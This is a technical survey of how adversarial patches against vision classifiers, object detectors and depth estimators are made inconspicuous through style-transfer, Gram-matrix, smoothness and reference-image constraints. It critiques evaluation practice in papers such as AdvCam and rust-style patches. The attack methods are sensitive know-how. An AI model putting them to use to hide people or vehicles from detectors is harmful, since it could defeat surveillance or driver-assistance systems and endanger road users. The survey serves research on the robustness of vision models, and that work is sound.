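# Style-transfer and perceptual-loss constraints for inconspicuous adversarial patches

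## Adversarial patches and the terms that shape their appearance

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image, often a printed sheet or sticker, whose pattern makes a computer vision model err when the region is in view. The attacked model, called the victim model, may be a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image; a detector, which draws boxes around objects; or a segmentation model, which labels every pixel. Researchers find the pattern by numerical optimisation. If they optimise only for the model's failure, the result usually looks like a square of bright, multicoloured noise. Many therefore add terms to the optimisation that constrain the patch's appearance, for example to a painting style, a logo or a set of printable inks. Each term narrows the choice of patterns, which may weaken the attack, help it survive printing, or make people less likely to notice the patch.

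### How a patch is made

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, set out the basic procedure for classifiers. They take a training image, rotate and scale the current patch at random, paste it at a random position and run the classifier on the result. The classifier returns a probability for the class that the patch is meant to produce, for example "toaster". Every operation between the patch and that probability is differentiable, so backpropagation can trace the effect of each patch pixel on the output. This gives a gradient, a list of the small pixel changes that would raise the probability. The optimiser changes the patch accordingly and repeats the cycle with another image and another random view. In symbols, the finished patch is

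$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

where $A$ pastes patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after transformation $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the target class. In their demonstration a classifier labelled a photograph of a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. With the printed sticker on the table, it answered "toaster" with 99%.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, adapted the loop to a person detector, YOLOv2, to make people disappear from its output. They first ran the detector on photographs of pedestrians to get a box around each person. They then pasted the patch at a fixed position in each box and ran the detector again. The loss was the highest remaining "objectness" score, which is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object. They kept the detector's weights frozen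 and changed only the patch pixels.

Both studies are several years old, but their approach is still in use. The default objective in *AdvScene*, a 2026 evaluation of how patches perform across whole scenes, includes random views, a printability term, a smoothness term and a limit on the size of the change.

### Why unconstrained patches look like noise

The attack loss depends only on the victim model's output, so it does not reward similar neighbouring pixels, muted colours or a recognisable subject. A patch of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour channels has 196,608 values, and the optimiser can change any of them to lower the loss.

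Outside security research, work on *Feature Visualization* also uses derivatives to change an image step by step, in this case until it excites a chosen neuron. Without some form of regularisation, these images also tend to fill with fine, meaningless texture. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularisation methods to address this and obtained clearer images. The appearance terms in patch research serve a similar purpose, but the attack must still work when they are applied.

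The defence in *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing* (2022) relies on the observation that patches tend to add many bright, saturated colours. It blacks out pixels whose surroundings combine many hues with high saturation. In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) treats bright colours as a serious drawback for the attacker because people spot them easily. This is a claim about human judgement, so it needs to be tested with people.

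Calling these patches "noise" is a slight simplification. The patches in *LaVAN* (2018) cover only 2% of the image and partly resemble the class they imitate, with traces of fur, eyes or beaks. One patch by Thys and colleagues came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

### Why small perturbations are fragile in front of a camera

Earlier attacks were hard to notice because they changed every pixel of an image by a tiny amount. This method requires control of the image file. A physical attacker cannot change every part of a scene, and printers and cameras both alter what they reproduce.

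Printing and photographing an adversarial image is more likely to destroy the attack when the perturbation is subtle. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images, photographed them roughly straight on with a phone, and counted how many no longer fooled the classifier. This process destroyed 12.5% of the attacks made with a coarse one-step method that could shift each pixel by up to 16 levels out of 255, and 90.3% of those made with a finer, iterative method limited to 4 levels.

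Subtle perturbations survive less often when photographed from further away. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. For an iterative attack on a YOLO detector, the share of perturbations that stopped working rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres, because the fine pattern blurs. The detector also missed most of the unaltered prints at the longer distance, so the 86% is based on fewer usable cases than it appears to be. In the same experiment, one coarser attack, aimed at a classifier, worked better from further away. Some small perturbations can therefore survive being photographed, but most subtle ones do not.

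*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) proposed the remedy that patch research adopted, expectation over transformation. At every step, the method draws random changes of angle, size, position, lighting and camera noise, and optimises the average result over them. A pattern that works only at one scale or in one light scores badly on average, so the optimisation moves away from it. Athalye and colleagues used the method to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The random rotations and positions in the patch loop apply the same idea, and Brown and colleagues also averaged over background images.

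Athalye and colleagues report that an object generally has to be changed more to stay adversarial under a wider range of transformations. An appearance term, however, limits how far the pattern may depart from something harmless, so a patch that has to be both robust and inconspicuous has fewer possible patterns than one that has to meet only one of these aims.

### The general objective

Most of the methods in this field fit one formula. The optimiser looks for the patch that minimises

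$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[L_{\text{attack}}(A(p,x,l,t))\big] \;+\; \sum_j w_j\, L_j(p)$$

The first part is the attack loss, which is averaged over images and views and is low when the victim model fails. Each $L_j$ measures one kind of departure from the intended appearance, and its weight $w_j$ sets how much that departure adds to the total loss. Thys and colleagues used two such terms, for printability and smoothness, and chose both weights empirically.

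The weight $w$ on an appearance term sets the trade-off between the patch's appearance and the strength of the attack. Suppose there is one such term and the optimisation has reached a point where no small change to the patch lowers the total loss. Any small change that improves the appearance then raises the attack loss by about $w$ units for each unit it cuts from the appearance loss. If $w$ is zero, the term has no effect and the noise returns. A very large $w$ makes the optimiser reproduce the wanted appearance almost exactly, which leaves little freedom for the attack.

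Weights can't be compared directly between papers, because some authors sum a term over all pixels and others take the mean. For a patch of 256 by 256 pixels, the two differ by a factor of 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 can be mild or severe depending on the term it multiplies.

Five constraints account for most of the work on inconspicuous patches:

- A style term compares the textures and colours of the patch with those of a chosen artwork or photograph.
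- A reference-image term keeps the patch close to one harmless picture.
- A shape constraint confines the pattern to an outline, such as a logo.
- A smoothness penalty charges for differences between neighbouring pixels.
- A printability term charges for colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

Methods based on generative adversarial networks (GANs) or diffusion models instead draw the whole patch from a learned model of what images look like.

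### Penalties and hard constraints

Each of these ideas can enter the optimisation as a penalty, which adds a weighted term to the loss for departing from the wanted appearance, or as a hard constraint, which makes departing from it impossible. Brown and colleagues used both. They described a patch in which no pixel may differ from a starting image by more than a fixed amount, which is a hard constraint. For another patch, they minimised the overall distance to a tie-dye pattern, which is a penalty, and cut the result to the outline of a peace sign, another hard constraint.

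Penalties are easier to compute than hard limits. Athalye and colleagues replaced their hard limit on visible change with a weighted penalty partly to avoid a complicated projection, the step that forces an image back into the permitted set. However, a penalty doesn't guarantee the final appearance, so someone has to inspect the finished patch. It also constrains only the properties it measures. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that vehicle colours drifted during the attack while the style loss hardly changed, and adds a separate colour term to prevent this.

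Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, use a stricter method. They study decals on vehicle roofs seen from above, and pass every candidate through a projection that removes detail too fine for the camera and moves colours to a fixed list of inks. They also use weighted penalties, but only to steer the search among patches that the projection permits. For one decal size, the full set of constraints cut the number of free values from 196,608 to 378. A hard constraint like this limits the patch's appearance before the search begins, but the permitted set may contain no strong attack.

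### Universal patches and patches fitted to one image

A universal patch has to work on many images, while a fitted patch only has to work on the image it was optimised on. The difference in effect is large enough to make comparisons of pictures from different papers misleading. Shrestha and colleagues measured it on 24 simulated aerial frames, using the share of vehicle pixels outside the decal that a segmentation model lost. Without appearance constraints, the share was 47.0% for patches fitted to single frames and 6.5% for a universal patch. Under the full constraints, it was 26.2% and 3.0%.

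The fitted patches also had an easier task because the team optimised them without random views and tested them on the same frames. Shrestha and colleagues therefore treat them as an upper bound, not a usable attack. Still, the comparison shows that requiring a patch to work across many scenes can weaken it more than constraining its appearance does. Readers can therefore conclude little from a striking image of a camouflaged patch unless they know how many scenes it had to work in.

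### How researchers measure success

Attack success rate is the share of correctly handled cases that the model gets wrong once the patch is added. It excludes cases such as a vehicle that the detector misses even without the patch, because the patch did not cause that error.

The rate depends heavily on which model the researchers test. In a white-box test, they optimise the patch with the victim model's own gradients. In a transfer test, they optimise it on another model and hope the effect carries over. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) calls transfer attacks "grey-box", while *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) counts them as black-box. White-box results are usually much better, as they were for most of the patches in *APRICOT* (2019), a dataset of printed patches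 aimed at object detectors. Thys and colleagues also found that their patches transferred poorly to a detector with a different architecture.

Whether a test is digital or printed matters just as much. In a digital test, researchers paste the patch into image files. In a printed test, they place a physical copy in a scene and photograph it. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that many evaluations stay digital, and that printed tests often present isolated successes without a fair basis for comparison. The two kinds of test can differ in which effects appear, as well as in how strong those effects are. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes patches meant to hide a red traffic light and create a false green one. With one loss term, the attack succeeded digitally but only hid the red light outdoors.

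Any object stuck on a vehicle or held in front of a person may cause some failures by covering part of the target, so even a careful attack success rate may include failures that the patch's optimisation did not cause. A size-matched control, which is an unoptimised design of the same size in the same place, measures this effect. Net attack success is the attack success rate minus the control's rate.

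In a simulated transfer test by Shrestha and colleagues on the detector FCOS, their optimised decal had a success rate of 0.053, compared with 0.049 for a plain decal. Net attack success was therefore 0.004, meaning that the optimised pattern made the detector miss about four more of every 1,000 vehicles it had found. Transfer alone does not explain the low figure, because the net rate was only 0.017 on RetinaNet, a detector whose gradients were used to optimise the decal.

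The result was different in the digital white-box test by Thys and colleagues, where the detector still found 87.14% of people behind a patch of random noise but only 26.46% behind the best optimised patch. The optimised patch therefore had a raw success rate of 73.5%, compared with 12.9% for the noise control, which leaves a net effect of about 61 percentage points. Their attack targeted people at ground level and constrained the patch's appearance far less than the roof-decal attack did, so the two results do not contradict each other. The controls are needed to tell how much of either success rate came from the pattern.

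Corrections differ in what they remove. *AdvScene* subtracts the failures that occur without a patch, which accounts for difficult viewpoints but not for the effect of covering the target. Subtracting the failures caused by a size-matched control accounts for the covering, but can understate a strong attack when the control causes many failures. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) therefore counts only the images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey patch. If the grey patch causes failures in 60 of 100 images, and the adversarial patch causes those 60 and 30 more, subtraction gives 0.30. Counting only the 40 images in which the model found the person behind the grey patch gives 30 out of 40, or 0.75.

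## Style loss and patches made by neural style transfer

A style term pushes a patch towards the look of a picture chosen by the attacker, called the style image, without requiring the patch to copy it. The style image might show rusted metal, tree bark or the stains on an old road sign. Most style terms use a measure of similarity from image synthesis, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2016) used in *Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* to render ordinary photographs in the style of well-known paintings.

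### The Gram matrix

Gatys and colleagues compare images with the help of VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional neural network trained to recognise objects. Each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. A filter's output is high wherever a certain pattern occurs, for example an edge at a particular angle, and the grid of its outputs is a feature map. If layer $l$ has $N_l$ filters and each map has $M_l$ positions, the maps fit into a table $F^l$ with one row for each filter and one column for each position. The Gram matrix multiplies every pair of rows together:

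$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_{k} F^l_{ik}F^l_{jk}$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of the Gram matrix is the product of the outputs of filters $i$ and $j$ at each position, summed over all positions. It is large if both filters have high outputs in the same places. On the diagonal, where $i=j$, each entry is the sum of one filter's squared outputs.

The style loss measures the difference between the Gram matrix of the new image and that of the style image, written $A^l$:

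$$E_l = \frac{1}{4N_l^2M_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(G^l_{ij}-A^l_{ij}\big)^2, \qquad L_{\text{style}} = \sum_l w_l E_l$$

The weight $w_l$ sets how much each layer contributes to the style loss. Gatys and colleagues used the first layer in each of the network's five blocks and gave all five a weight of 1/5. They started from white noise and changed its pixels step by step to lower the loss. The style loss is differentiable, so a patch optimiser can add its gradient to that of the attack loss.

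### What the style loss leaves free

Suppose a layer has only two filters and four positions. The table gives the filters' outputs for a style image and two other images, with the resulting Gram entries and style loss.

| Image | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | $G_{11}$ | $G_{22}$ | $G_{12}$ | Style loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style image | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Same features, rearranged | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
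| Same outputs, paired differently | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1/32 |

In the rearranged image, the two filters' outputs at each position have moved together. For instance, the position where filter 1 gives 2 and filter 2 gives 1 has moved from third to first. The sums contain the same products in a different order, so the Gram matrix stays the same and the style loss is zero. In the last image, each filter still has the same set of outputs, but the two filters no longer respond in the same place. The equal entries $G_{12}$ and $G_{21}$ both fall from 2 to 0, which gives a loss of 8/256, or 1/32.

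Style loss constrains which features occur together but leaves their arrangement largely free. A vision model combines features according to their relative positions, so two images with the same style loss can get different labels. An attacker can therefore use the optimiser to search for an arrangement of rust marks or bark that has the right style and produces the wrong label.

This freedom appears in the original work on style transfer, where Gatys and colleagues got four different pictures in the same style by changing only the white noise they started from.

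The Gram matrix also does not fully determine the filter outputs. A filter with outputs 1, 1, 1, 1 and a filter with outputs 2, 0, 0, 0 both have a diagonal entry of 4, although the first has twice the mean and no variation. The review *Neural Style Transfer* (2017) gives this ambiguity as the main reason Gram-based results can be unstable. It may also help explain the colour drift in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*.

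### How overlapping filters and several layers narrow this freedom

Features in a real image can't move as freely as the numbers in the table. Each VGG-19 filter covers 3 by 3 positions of the layer below, so neighbouring outputs depend on many of the same pixels, and moving one feature usually changes others. Outputs in deeper layers also depend on larger areas of the image. An output in the first layer depends on a square 3 pixels wide, and one in the first layer of the fifth block depends on a square 156 pixels wide. Matching the Gram matrix at that depth constrains how details fit together within such a square, but not where the square lies in the picture.

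Gatys, Ecker and Bethge had measured style in this way before they applied it to paintings. In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, they generated textures by matching the Gram matrices of more and more layers. Matching only the lowest layer produced textures with little structure that were close to noise, while matching every layer up to the fourth pooling stage produced textures almost indistinguishable from the natural ones they imitated. A patch optimized with a style term on the lowest layer alone could therefore have a low style loss and still look like noise.

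The number of Gram entries roughly indicates how much the extra layers constrain the patch. The first layer has 64 filters, which give 2,080 distinct entries, one for each pair of filters, including each filter paired with itself. The five layers used for style transfer have 305,888 in total, more than the 196,608 values in a colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels. Many of these entries contain overlapping information, so they impose fewer than 305,888 independent constraints. Still, a patch that matched them all exactly could be altered far less for an attack than the small example suggests.

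In practice the style term is a penalty, so the optimiser can match the style less closely to make the attack stronger. Gatys and colleagues describe a similar compromise between the style of a painting and the content of a photograph. Usually no image matches both perfectly, so they adjust the weights on the style and content losses until the picture looks right.

### Style as a distribution of features

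Gatys and colleagues showed that the Gram matrix works for transferring style, but they did not fully explain why. In *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved that the style loss is equivalent to a known statistical measure of how much two sets of samples differ. Each sample is a column of $F^l$, which holds all the filter outputs at one position, so each image gives one set of samples.

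Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a standard way to measure this. It uses a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two samples are. With $f$ for the samples of the new image, $s$ for those of the style image and $M$ samples in each, the squared discrepancy is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{a,b}\big[k(f_a,f_b) + k(s_a,s_b) - 2k(f_a,s_b)\big]$$

The squared maximum mean discrepancy is low when samples from different images resemble each other as much as samples from the same image do. Li and colleagues showed that, with the second-order polynomial kernel $k(x,y)=(x^{\mathsf T}y)^2$, the style loss of one layer equals this squared discrepancy divided by $4N_l^2$. For the last image in the table, the kernel sums are 37 and 29 within the two images and 29 between them, so the squared discrepancy is $(37 + 29 - 2 \times 29)/16 = 8/16$. Dividing by $4 \times 2^2$ gives 1/32, the same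 loss as before.

This result treats the samples as an unordered set, which explains why the style loss ignores their positions. Style transfer matches feature distributions only partially, however, because this kernel depends only on products of two outputs. Two different distributions can have the same products and therefore a discrepancy of zero. *Style is a Distribution of Features* (2020) gives the example of a set of features and its exact negative, which the kernel cannot tell apart. That case does not arise after VGG-19's rectifiers, which remove negative values, but distributions with different means can still be confused.

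Li and colleagues also replaced the Gram matrix with other measures, including a Gaussian kernel, a linear kernel, and the mean and standard deviation of each feature map. All of them transferred style reasonably well, and the linear kernel gave comparable pictures with less computation. In the higher layers, however, the linear kernel produced thick strokes, while the polynomial kernel produced finer detail. Patch research therefore uses the Gram matrix by convention rather than necessity, and another measure would let the attack vary the patch in different ways.

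### How AdvCam combines a style with an attack

*Adversarial Camouflage* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) added an attack loss to neural style transfer. Its method, AdvCam, starts with one photograph of the object that the classifier should mislabel. The attacker masks a region of the photograph and picks a style image. After every update, the program restores all pixels outside the masked region, which is a hard constraint on where the photograph can change. Within the region, only penalties control the appearance, and AdvCam sets no limit on how much a pixel's value may change.

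The quantity to minimise is

$$L = (L_s + L_c + L_m) + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}$$

The style loss $L_s$ adds up the squared differences between the Gram matrices of features from the altered photograph and the style image. A separate network can supply these features, so the attacker does not need the victim model to compute the style loss. The method section lists all of this network's convolutional layers, but the experiments section refers to the layers of an earlier method for photographic style transfer, which leaves some doubt about which layers produced the published results.

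The content loss $L_c$ keeps the deep features of the altered photograph close to those of the original, and the smoothness loss $L_m$ reduces differences between neighbouring pixels. Duan and colleagues treat both as optional. They compared three groups of images made with and without them, at the same $\lambda$. The content loss helped preserve a traffic sign but made little difference to a table lamp, and the smoothness loss improved the surface only slightly. They judged this by eye and did not report whether either term changed the success rate. The content loss could plausibly lower it, since it holds deep features in place while the attack has to change the features the label depends on.

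The attack loss $L_{\text{adv}}$ depends on the attacker's goal. If any wrong label is enough, the optimiser lowers the log-probability of the correct class. If the attack targets a particular wrong label, the optimiser also raises the log-probability of that class.

AdvCam fixes the weights of the appearance terms and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ on the attack, so a higher $\lambda$ strengthens the attack but constrains style less. In several experiments, Duan and colleagues started at 1,000 and raised $\lambda$ in steps of 1,000 until the attack succeeded or $\lambda$ reached 10,000. For each image, this tends to find the most faithful style that still fools the model. It also allows up to ten attempts per image, which makes the success rates hard to compare with those of a method that gets only one attempt.

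### Optimising for the worst view

For printed patches, AdvCam replaces the average in expectation over transformation with a worst case. Duan and colleagues minimise the highest attack loss over the random views:

$$\min_{x'}\Big[(L_s+L_c+L_m) + \max_{T}\,\lambda L_{\text{adv}}\big(o+T(x')\big)\Big]$$

The transformation $T$ rotates and resizes the altered image $x'$ and shifts its colours to imitate changes in lighting. The term $o$ is a random background photograph.

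The two rules can lead to different patches. Suppose one design has an attack loss of 1 from the front and 9 from the side, while another has a loss of 6 from both. Expectation over transformation would select the first, which has the lower average loss (5 against 6), while AdvCam would select the second, which has the lower worst loss (6 against 9). The worst-case rule suits an attack that must work from every angle, but a single very difficult view can dominate the optimisation. Duan and colleagues did not compare the two rules, so their results do not show whether the change helped.

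### AdvCam in digital tests

Duan and colleagues optimised their patches on one VGG-19 network and tested them on another. They trained the two separately on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This is an easy transfer test because the networks share an architecture and training data, and it does not show how well the patches would work on a different kind of model.

In the largest test, they attacked 2,000 ImageNet images from 50 categories with randomly chosen styles and positions, varying the weight $\lambda$ and the size of the region. With the region fixed, raising $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the success rate by up to 20%. With $\lambda$ fixed, enlarging the region from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels increased it by up to 40%. The area grew ninefold and $\lambda$ tenfold, so over similar ranges, enlarging the region helped the attack more than loosening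 the style constraint did. Targeted attacks were much harder than untargeted ones.

A larger region also covers more of the object, and Duan and colleagues report no size-matched control. They could have made a good one by running AdvCam's optimisation with $\lambda$ set to zero, which would give a region in the chosen style with no attack in it. The lack of a control matters most for the untargeted results, because covering part of a backpack may well stop a classifier from recognising it but is unlikely to produce the specific wrong label the attacker chose.

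Position mattered less than size in the examples that Duan and colleagues show. They got a backpack classified as a tank and a poncho as a traffic light by altering regions either at the centre of the object or away from it. In other examples they altered only the object's surroundings. A changed price tag made the classifier label a revolver as toilet tissue, and posters on a wall behind a parked minivan made it label the minivan as a traffic light. They chose these backgrounds carefully, so the examples show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work.

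A smaller experiment compared AdvCam with two other attacks on 150 images, each with a set target label. The other attacks were the unconstrained adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues and projected gradient descent (PGD), which here could change each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255. PGD succeeded on 132 images (88%), AdvCam on 122 (81%) and the patch on 101 (67%).

These counts do not show that a style constraint strengthens a patch. AdvCam could change the main region of the object, while the unconstrained patch had to fit in a circle inside that region. AdvCam could also raise $\lambda$ after a failure. Duan and colleagues ran the experiment to collect successful images for a study of human judgement and did not present the counts as a comparison of strength.

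### AdvCam in print

For the printed tests, Duan and colleagues photographed an object with a phone and optimised the altered region on that photograph. They printed the result on A4 or A3 paper, placed it on the object or used it in place of the object, and took 20 new photographs with the same phone from various angles and distances.

They set up three scenes. In the first, a pattern that blended into the texture of a tree made the classifier output "street sign". In the second, a logo of the cartoon character Pikachu on a sports shirt changed the label from "jersey" to "Irish terrier". In the third, they added three styles of natural-looking stain to a street sign, with "barbershop" as the target label.

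Duan and colleagues explain how they would measure success in these tests but report no success rate for any of them. They show successful photographs and call the attack effective, but a reader cannot tell whether it worked in all 20 photographs or only a few. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% if the photographs were independent. Photographs of one printout under similar conditions are not independent, so the uncertainty would be greater.

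On the tree, PGD succeeded only when it could change pixel values by up to 128 out of 255, which made the pattern easy to see. On the shirt, it failed even at that setting. This supports AdvCam's main idea that a printed attack needs large changes, so it is better to make them look like something ordinary than to make them small.

AdvCam fits each patch to a single image. The random backgrounds, rotations and colour shifts prepare the patch for new photographs of the same object, but AdvCam does not optimise it for a second jersey or a different street sign. Its pictures are therefore evidence only of what an attacker can do to one known object. A universal patch in the same style could be much weaker, as the universal roof decals of Shrestha and colleagues were.

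### Rust-style patches

AdvCam leaves the choice of region to the attacker. *Rust-Style Patch* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) automates this choice and targets object detectors instead of classifiers. It uses an attention technique to estimate where changes to the image would most affect the model's output, and a preset threshold limits the total size of these areas. Style transfer then makes the areas look like rust, while an attack loss steers the changes toward making the detector miss the object.

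In the digital tests, the success rate was 95.7% on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, and 78.2% on NWPU VHR-10, a dataset of aerial images. The physical tests were also part of the COCO work, so the 78.2% figure comes from altered image files, not from printed rust patches photographed from the air.

Deng and colleagues also measured how the attack's success changed with patch size. They give size as a percentage, apparently the share of the attacked object that the patch covers. They measure appearance with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

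| Patch size | Attack success rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0% | 7.7% | 0.985 |
| 10.2% | 61.5% | 0.917 |
| 13.5% | 95.7% | 0.913 |
| 20.4% | 96.2% | 0.897 |
| 33.6% | 96.6% | 0.854 |
| 40.0% | 97.1% | 0.812 |

Almost all of the gain comes from enlarging the patch from 6% to 13.5%. Tripling the size beyond that adds only 1.4 percentage points and makes the image differ more from the original. AdvCam's tests also showed a strong effect of size, but the rust results suggest that this effect levels off once the patch covers the areas that matter most to the detector. Comparing two style patches could therefore be misleading if one is below this size and the other above it.

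The physical tests gave lower rates, 70.6% indoors and 65.3% outdoors. Deng and colleagues compared their rust patch with the sticker attack from *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which reached 72.7% indoors and 56.7% outdoors. The rust patch did about as well indoors and better outdoors with roughly half the area (13.5% versus 24.0%), and it had a higher SSIM (0.861 versus 0.558). A third method, NaturalAE, did best outdoors at 72.0%, but it altered the whole object.

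Some of the difference in SSIM is due to patch size, since a smaller patch leaves more of the image unchanged. Size does not seem to explain all of it, because a rust patch of 33.6% still had an SSIM of 0.854 in the digital tests. SSIM compares an image with its original and does not measure whether a person would mistake the altered part for rust.

Preparing the rust patch for physical conditions raised its success rate from 22.0% to 70.6%, while its similarity score (SSIM) fell only from 0.889 to 0.858. The style therefore left enough freedom to make the pattern much more robust. AdvCam had included such a step, but its effect was not measured.

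### A style patch against depth estimation

Some driver-assistance systems rely on monocular depth estimation, which works out the distance to each point of a scene from a single camera image. In *Physical Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation with Optimal Adversarial Patches*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2022) attacked it with a patch made using a style-transfer loss and placed on the back of a vehicle.

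Their method optimises the patch's region along with its pattern. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), the optimiser searches for the best rectangle on the vehicle and keeps it as small as the attack allows. The style-transfer loss gives the pattern an unobtrusive look, and expectation over transformation prepares it for changes in size, rotation, brightness and saturation. Like the rust patch, this patch is meant to be inconspicuous in both size and appearance.

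Cheng and colleagues caused a mean depth error of more than 6 metres with a patch covering one ninth of the vehicle's rear. The attack also succeeded in 93% of cases against a 3D object detector that uses the estimated depth. When they drove three routes with a real vehicle, the share of video frames in which the detector found the vehicle fell from 90.70% to 5.16%.

These field results are much stronger evidence than AdvCam's printed examples. They come from continuous video, so the researchers did not pick favourable moments, and they include the detection rate without the patch. Covering part of the vehicle may have caused some of the drop of 85.5 percentage points, but probably not most of it, since the patch covers only one ninth of the rear.

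According to *APARATE* (2023), the patch by Cheng and colleagues changes the estimated depth only where it overlaps the vehicle, whereas its own attack makes the whole object disappear from the depth map. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* (2024) also criticises earlier patches for their limited reach, and varies the patch's shape to extend it. Both papers propose competing attacks, so both benefit from stressing the weaknesses of earlier ones.

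The criticism in *APARATE* is compatible with the field results because it is about how much of the depth map changes, while the field tests measured whether a detector still found the vehicle. A detector can miss a vehicle when only part of the vehicle's depth is wrong. But a system that uses the depth map differently, such as to keep clear of any nearby surface, might still register the unaffected parts.

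### Blending a patch into its surroundings

The methods described so far take their style from a picture that the attacker chooses, which has to suit the scene. For example, rust that looks ordinary on old metal would look odd on a new car. *Adversarial Patch Steganography Enhancement through Localized Style Fusion* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead takes the style from the part of the image that the patch will cover, so the style changes with the patch's location.

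Class activation maps, which mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's label, determine where the patch goes. The maps of several models are combined to find a region to which more than one model is sensitive. The optimisation then uses four losses. A classification loss drives the attack, a style loss and a content loss compare the patch with the local image, and a boundary loss addresses the edge between the two. The edge needs a separate term because the Gram matrix disregards position, so a patch can have exactly the right texture and still end in a visible line.

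For style and content, Xie and colleagues use a cosine distance instead of a squared difference. A cosine distance compares the proportions between the entries of two matrices and is unaffected by their overall size. If every filter output doubled, every Gram entry would be four times as large, so the squared difference would rise sharply while the cosine distance would remain zero. This could reduce the penalty on a patch that has the right texture but stronger contrast than its surroundings.

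Xie and colleagues conclude that people cannot detect their patches. The abstract gives no figures for this claim or for the strength of the attack, so the claim is less well supported than the measured results for rust or depth estimation. A patch that closely matches one piece of background will match it less well once the object moves or the light changes, so the method is better suited to image files and fixed objects than to a moving vehicle.

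Research on aerial and satellite images has continued to use style transfer. *STEAM* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines it with an attention mechanism to attack models that classify whole scenes. *Background Attack Based on Visual Concealment for Remote Sensing* applies style transfer to the ground around an object and leaves the object unaltered, as AdvCam did with its price tag and posters. It uses two appearance constraints, one on the style of the local background and one on similarity to the background as a whole. The second constraint helps keep the larger scene intact, which a style loss does not ensure by matching local texture alone.

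## Keeping a patch close to a reference image

A style term lets the optimiser put rust or bark textures anywhere in the patch. A reference-image term is stricter because the finished patch has to resemble one particular picture, such as a photograph of a dog, a painting or the piece of background that the patch will cover. The attacker can impose this resemblance as a penalty or as a hard constraint. Every measure of difference from the reference gives little or no weight to some kinds of change, and the attack can use those changes.

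### Distances between pixel values

The simplest rule limits how far each value may move. With $p_i$ for the values of the patch, $r_i$ for those of the reference and $\varepsilon$ for the limit,

$$|p_i - r_i| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

After each update, the program moves any value outside this range back to the nearest end. If the limit is 16 levels out of 255 and the reference value is 100, the patch value stays between 84 and 116. This hard constraint is the same across the whole image, so it forbids a 17-level speck in a hedge that people won't see, even though it allows a 16-level pattern across a clear sky that they may well see.

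The rule limits the largest change to any value, called the $L_\infty$ distance. The survey by Guesmi and colleagues lists two other common approximations of visible difference: $L_0$, which counts the changed pixels, and $L_2$, the Euclidean distance. Two changes with the same $L_2$ distance can differ widely in $L_0$ and $L_\infty$. In a colour patch of 256 by 256 pixels, for example, changing every value by 4 levels gives the same $L_2$ distance as turning about 16 black pixels white.

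Penalties often use the squared Euclidean distance, so doubling a change quadruples its penalty. The optimiser therefore tends to spread an attack over many pixels as small changes, which printing and photography often destroy.

Cosine similarity treats the patch and the reference as two long lists of numbers and compares their directions:

$$c(p,r) = \frac{\sum_i p_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i p_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

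Halving every value of a patch leaves its cosine similarity to the reference unchanged, so this measure does not penalize an overall change in brightness. It also gives high scores to images that have little in common, because pixel values are never negative. In *MVPatch*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured a similarity of 97.45% between their reference picture and a flat grey square, and 92.82% for random noise. The score against a flat grey square equals $1/\sqrt{1+(\sigma/\mu)^2}$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reference's pixel values. A reference whose standard deviation is 23% of its mean therefore scores about 97%. Subtracting each image's mean first would remove this effect.

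### Colour difference and the hinged distance

Equal steps in red, green and blue values do not look equally large. The CIEDE2000 formula compares two colours in lightness, hue and chroma (the strength of the colour). It weights the three differences to follow human judgement and combines them into one number. Black and white are 100 units apart, and the smallest difference people can see between neighbouring swatches is about 1.

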